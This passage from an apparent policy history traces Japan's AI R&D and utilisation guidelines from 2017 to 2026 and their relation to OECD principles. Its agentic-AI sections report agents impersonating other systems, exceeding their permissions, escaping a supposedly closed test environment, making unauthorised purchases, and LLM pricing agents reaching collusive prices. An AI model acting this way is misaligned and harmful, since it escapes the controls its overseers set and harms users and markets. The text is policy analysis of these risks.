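Many of the complaints concerned the burden on developers. Respondents said that the maker of AI software could not guarantee that a finished product would be safe or controllable. The Conference accepted this and applied the principles to complete AI systems instead. It did not grant the general exemption that some wanted for researchers, because research had become difficult to separate from development, but it did exempt work in closed spaces, including secure "sandboxes", which isolate software from the rest of a network. A respondent in the second round objected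 that complete isolation was impractical for university laboratories. In its draft replies, the Ministry pointed out that the guidelines did not forbid anyone to work online.

Researchers had some reason to worry that the principles would not stay voluntary. In December the secretariat had suggested that governments could attach conditions based on the principles to public purchases and research grants. It had also proposed that independent bodies certify AI that followed the principles, perhaps with reduced legal liability for its users. Respondents objected that certification would inhibit development, and the Conference removed the proposal to avoid any impression that certification would be compulsory. The removal also meant that buyers lost a possible way to check developers' claims.

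Others thought the Conference was making rules too early. One respondent to the June draft argued that general-purpose AI, which could handle many kinds of task, was still far off and that including it could restrict research. The Conference still included it, and the draft reply noted that experts disagreed about when such AI would arrive and that no sharp line separated it from specialised AI. The reply promised only further discussion of the definition.

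At least one respondent wanted stricter rules and asked the Conference to state that AI must remain a tool, must not carry weapons and must not copy itself. The Conference preferred general language. It pointed to the ethics principle, which refers to international human rights and humanitarian law, and said that the controllability principle already took account of self-copying.

The scope of the guidelines was the most lasting problem. The secretariat at first avoided defining AI, and respondents complained that developers could not tell whether the guidelines applied to them. The Conference then defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge.

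Preferred Networks, a Japanese machine-learning company, criticised this definition in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (May 2018), an opinion addressed to a different government body that was drafting principles for a human-centred AI society. The company argued that the definition covered information systems in general, including Japanese typing software that reorders its suggestions based on a user's past choices and shopping sites that adapt to each customer. If the government meant such systems, the company said, it should drop the vague term "AI" and write principles for information systems. If it meant machine learning, it should rely on people who understood that technology's particular characteristics. The company warned that confusing the two could sacrifice benefits or distract from real risks.

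This criticism of the definition is fair, but it applies less to the approach behind it. The Conference deliberately chose a wide scope because even a narrow AI can affect many people once it is connected to other AI systems. The drawback is that developers of typing software and of self-driving cars receive the same nine principles, with little guidance on how much care each product needs.

It is unclear whether Preferred Networks ever took part in the Conference and withdrew. The member lists from June 2017 include nobody from the company, and in its 2018 opinion the company mentions neither membership nor a departure. According to the Ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), the Conference released the guidelines on 28 July 2017 with nine principles, still as a draft for international discussion.

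## What became of the guidelines and the risk framing, 2017 to 2026

Japan soon took the draft guidelines abroad. In September 2017, the G7's ministers for information technology and industry met in Turin, Italy, and endorsed a vision of "human-centric" AI. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018) quotes an annex to their declaration, in which the ministers traced the debate back to the Takamatsu meeting and cited the "A.I. R&D Guidelines" of the Ministry's experts as an example of events that had helped people exchange views. The ministers added that more discussion was needed, and they did not adopt the nine principles.

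The OECD and the Ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. The OECD later convened more than fifty experts to draft principles, and in May 2019 its Council adopted a Recommendation on AI that contains five principles. In June the G20, chaired by Japan, adopted the G20 AI Principles, which use the OECD's text. Japan had proposed a non-binding international framework of this kind at Takamatsu three years earlier.

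### How much came from Japan

In its 2022 report, the Conference said the Takamatsu meeting prompted the G7 and OECD discussions that preceded the 2019 principles. The Ministry went further in slides from January 2024, claiming that Japan had led the debate ahead of the rest of the world. The OECD's background note to its Recommendation begins with the OECD's own 2016 forum on AI, then turns to the Paris conference.

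These accounts are compatible. Japan clearly helped to put AI on the agenda and organise the discussion. But neither account shows that the OECD's experts took a principle from the Japanese draft, and the texts are only loosely similar.

| Subject | Japan's 2017 draft | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Attention to supervision by humans or other trustworthy AI, and to stopping, disconnecting or repairing a system | No separate principle; safeguards such as a capacity for human determination | Human oversight, and mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
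| Safety | Care to avoid harm to life, body or property through actuators or similar means | No unreasonable safety risk throughout a system's life, including under foreseeable misuse | Much the same |
| Transparency | Verifiable inputs and outputs, and explanations within a reasonable scope | Information that lets people understand an outcome and challenge it | The same aim, with more detail on data sources and on a system's limits |

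The OECD's safety principle is broader than Japan's because it also covers harm that doesn't come from a moving part. Its transparency principle focuses on the person affected, such as a loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal, while Japan's focuses on what a developer can verify and explain.

In 2024 the OECD added a provision on controllability that is close to what the Conference had written seven years earlier. The idea was common by then, so the similarity may not reflect Japanese influence. The American standards institute NIST, for example, had given similar advice in its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

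None of the five OECD principles deals with the risks of connecting AI systems to one another, the idea that had set the Japanese work apart. The clearest documented borrowing between the two was in 2024, when Japan's ministries rewrote their own guidelines and based them partly on the OECD's principles.

### From two guidelines to one

The 2017 draft was for developers, and its comments on collaboration covered the need to watch for unintended events when AI systems connect. In August 2019 the Conference added the AI Utilization Guidelines for people and companies that use AI or provide AI services. These also have a collaboration principle, which includes a warning that networking AI systems may cause or amplify risks.

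The Conference then shifted its focus from the possible effects of AI networks to companies' current practices. It adopted the theme of safe and trustworthy AI in society and spent three years collecting examples of good practice. For the 2022 report, it heard from fifteen companies, experts and associations, including SoftBank, Panasonic and a railway company.

The Conference also reviewed both sets of guidelines in 2022, because many other bodies had published principles in the meantime and some companies' practices had gone beyond what the guidelines covered. The review produced a list of issues for a future revision.

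For that revision, the Ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry) merged the 2017 and 2019 guidelines with the economy ministry's own 2022 governance guidelines. They published the result as the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, according to the two ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 概要* (2024). The new guidelines address developers, providers and business users and, like their predecessors, are voluntary.

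Its ten common guidelines still include safety, transparency, security, privacy and accountability. Controllability became part of safety. Collaboration no longer has its own heading, but businesses should still pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together, a point the ministries list beside open innovation. The main text therefore still clearly presents connection as a benefit, but no longer includes the warning from 2019.

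### What survived of the ten risk types

*AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026) lists the ministries' 21 current categories of risk. These categories do not follow the study group's list, so the matches below are approximate.

| Type of risk in 2016 | Nearest category in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security | Attacks on AI systems; leaks of confidential information |
| Communications network | None |
| Opacity | Black boxes and inadequate explanation |
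| Loss of control | None |
| Accidents | Accidents that threaten life |
| Crime | Misuse |
| Consumers | None, though financial loss covers part of it |
| Privacy | Improper handling of personal information |
| Dignity and autonomy | Excessive dependence; filter bubbles |
| Democracy and government | Harm to democracy |

Most of the risk types that would exist without any network remain on the list. The two clearest omissions are communications networks and loss of control, the types most closely tied to connection and autonomy. The list also adds categories for false output, intellectual property, energy use and unemployment, which the study group had left out of its risk study.

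The four stages and the ratings of timing, probability and damage are gone. The ministries now divide risks into technical ones, which are mainly specific to AI, and social ones, which already existed and which AI can cause or worsen.

In December 2025 the Ministry's secretariat considered giving businesses a formula for rating risks. Its slides proposed multiplying either the severity of a harm by how widely its effects spread, or the loss from an accident by its probability. The secretariat noted that the first formula works even when the probability is unknown, as it was when the study group tried to assess loss of control. According to the ministries' slides of March 2026, the revised guidelines explain how to prioritise risks by size and likelihood, and refer readers to other literature for more. Each company now has to make the risk judgements that the study group once tried to make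 on behalf of all of them.

### Soft law beside the AI law

The ministries revise the guidelines regularly. They issued version 1.01 in November 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026, when the law firm One Asia Lawyers described Japan's AI rules in a newsletter.

By then Japan also had an AI law, fully in force since 1 September 2025. It has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 places a duty on companies in practice. Article 13 provides for guidance, which the government's AI headquarters adopted in December 2025. The guidelines supply much of the practical detail. During the parliamentary debate, the government confirmed that existing guidelines would stay valid, as Susumu Hirano, now chair of the Conference's AI governance group, recalled in the Ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回） 議事概要* (2026).

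It is less certain how voluntary the guidelines remain. Hirano pointed out that under Article 7 companies "must cooperate" with government measures, while citizens and research bodies need only try to cooperate. The government nevertheless describes the companies' duty as a duty to make an effort.

Another member, Kozuka, suggested a different way the guidelines could gain legal force, according to the Ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). A developer whose product hurts someone is liable only if negligent, and a court would ask whether the developer had taken the steps that society regards as proper. Kozuka thought the guidelines could serve as a description of those steps. Hirano agreed but noted that there were hardly any precedents yet.

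If the courts take this view, the Conference's choice of soft law in 2017 will look better than its critics expected. The content of the guidelines would also matter much more, because a developer could defend itself by pointing to what they leave out.

In an October 2025 survey, 81% of respondents had heard of the guidelines, but only 46% used them. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, the economist who in 2017 had wanted a right to refuse unsafe connections, warned that these figures were not reassuring, because the survey had gone to members of technology associations, who are the guidelines' main audience and should all be using them. The survey may have missed some indirect use, however, since an industry body's security standards for finance include parts of the guidelines.

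### AI agents bring the network back

According to the secretariat's account of the year's activities, the governance group has done most of the work on the guidelines since 2025, and the Conference approves the results. Both bodies returned to the risks of networked AI systems when they took up AI agents, which choose and carry out actions to reach a goal.

At a joint meeting in March 2025, Osamu Sudoh, still the Conference's chair, warned that linking small language models could produce complex behaviour, and he wanted to examine how contracts should deal with it. The Ministry's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議（第 30 回） AI ガバナンス検討会（第 26 回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2025) also records a member, Hayashi, warning that developers and operators might entirely lose control of a highly autonomous AI and be unable to establish afterwards what had happened. An official replied that the guidelines called for logs and that the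 bill then before parliament provided for investigations.

Version 1.1, which the ministries published that month, did not define agents and mentioned their risks only in a footnote. In December the secretariat drafted a much fuller account, which proposed the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents pursue a goal together. It described three arrangements: one agent commands others, agents cooperate as equals, or agents compete.

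The secretariat's slides also list risks that arise between agents. An agent might impersonate another AI, seize another system's permissions or insert false information into messages so that cooperation breaks down. A malicious agent might enter a group and make the whole group less safe. The proposed measures included encrypting and auditing communications between systems, limiting links between agents and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. For agentic AI as a whole, the secretariat suggested returning to the 2019 collaboration principle.

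Much of this did not reach the final text. At the economy ministry's parallel panel on 10 February 2026, one comment favoured isolating agents and giving them as few permissions as possible, but questioned whether such security advice belonged in the guidelines. Another suggested that definitions and specific risks could be left to later years.

Six days later, Hayashi told the governance group that "monitoring" in the guidelines meant periodic checks and audits by people. Hayashi argued that agents that change their own behaviour while running need real-time technical monitoring and a way to cut them off. The Conference had called for research into such systems in 2017. An official answered that the ministries might need to add a fourth role, the "AI operator", to developers, providers and users. Hirano was cautious because the AI law relies on those three roles, but accepted that the boundaries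 between them were blurring.

Version 1.2 defines an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve particular goals. It recommends building in human judgement, granting agents minimal permissions, restricting the tools they can reach and checking their logs.

The annex to version 1.2 covers risks between several agents only in footnotes. In one, the ministries write that with agentic AI, a user's own AI may connect to others over the internet and become uncontrollable, and that networking may cause or amplify risks. The wording about networking closely follows the 2019 collaboration principle. In another, they expect that people alone may often be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems, and they want to study having AI systems monitor one another. This revives the 2017 idea of supervision by "other trustworthy AI" and still leaves open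 who could overrule the supervisor.

So the guidelines do cover risks between agents, but barely, and the ministries deliberately left the details for later years. There was a case for waiting, since experts still disagreed about the terms and Hayashi had warned that an ever-longer list of risks could hold companies back. But the secretariat already had a usable list in December and could have published it as provisional, as the study group had done with its scenarios.

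At the joint meeting on 12 March 2026, Sudoh, the chair, expected agentic AI to require a full response within the year. Sudoh had heard from companies where employees ran several agents and managers did not know what the agents were doing. Another member, Sakuma, reported a survey in which about nine in ten firms could not tell whether their business partners used AI, though only 47 firms had given valid answers. Firms that lack this information can do little with a warning about the risks of connected AI systems.

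Members also recommended that the next revision draw on a February 2026 OECD report on agentic AI, which Sudoh had helped discuss. They named two issues for the coming year: the role of human judgement, and liability when agents deal with one another.

### Three scenarios and later events

The following comparison is an outside reading, not the Conference's own, and the fit is loose in places.

In one scenario from 2016, an unexpected link between modules makes a robot misbehave. The secretariat's slides of December 2025 mention a flaw in an AI system for automating office work that let an agent with low-level permissions carry out operations that required higher ones. In both cases the danger comes from how parts of a system work together, but the second case involves only software, and the slides don't report any harm from the flaw.

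An unplanned connection could also undermine the 2017 draft's exemption for research in closed spaces. In a hypothetical case, testers tell an AI agent that it is in a simulation, but a mistaken setting has connected it to the internet. The agent could then reach real outside systems during work that its developers believed was exempt. The exemption is safe only if the space is actually closed, so somebody needs to check the barrier before the test begins.

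The drone that delivers unwanted goods has a closer counterpart in software that makes unwanted purchases. In the October 2025 consultation on the guidelines, a member of the expert panels wrote that agents sometimes bought or booked things without their user's knowledge, particularly when the user ran many at once. The secretariat's slides include a related incident with older technology, in which a voice assistant ordered an expensive product after a child spoke to it. News coverage then set off similar orders elsewhere, although the devices were not linked. The study group had suggested a complaints desk, but requiring approval before a purchase, as the secretariat proposed for high-risk actions, is better because it prevents the loss.

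The third comparison is with the Conference's 2017 warning about linking rival firms' pricing AIs, which came from its use cases and was not one of the twenty scenarios. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested a similar possibility in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. In their simulated market, language models setting prices for competing firms arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This supports the Conference's concern that pricing AIs could keep prices high, though a simulation cannot show how often this happens in real markets. It gives less support to the idea that links between the systems are the cause, because the models could not communicate with one another and could only observe past prices and sales. A rule against linking rivals' systems would therefore not have prevented the high prices.
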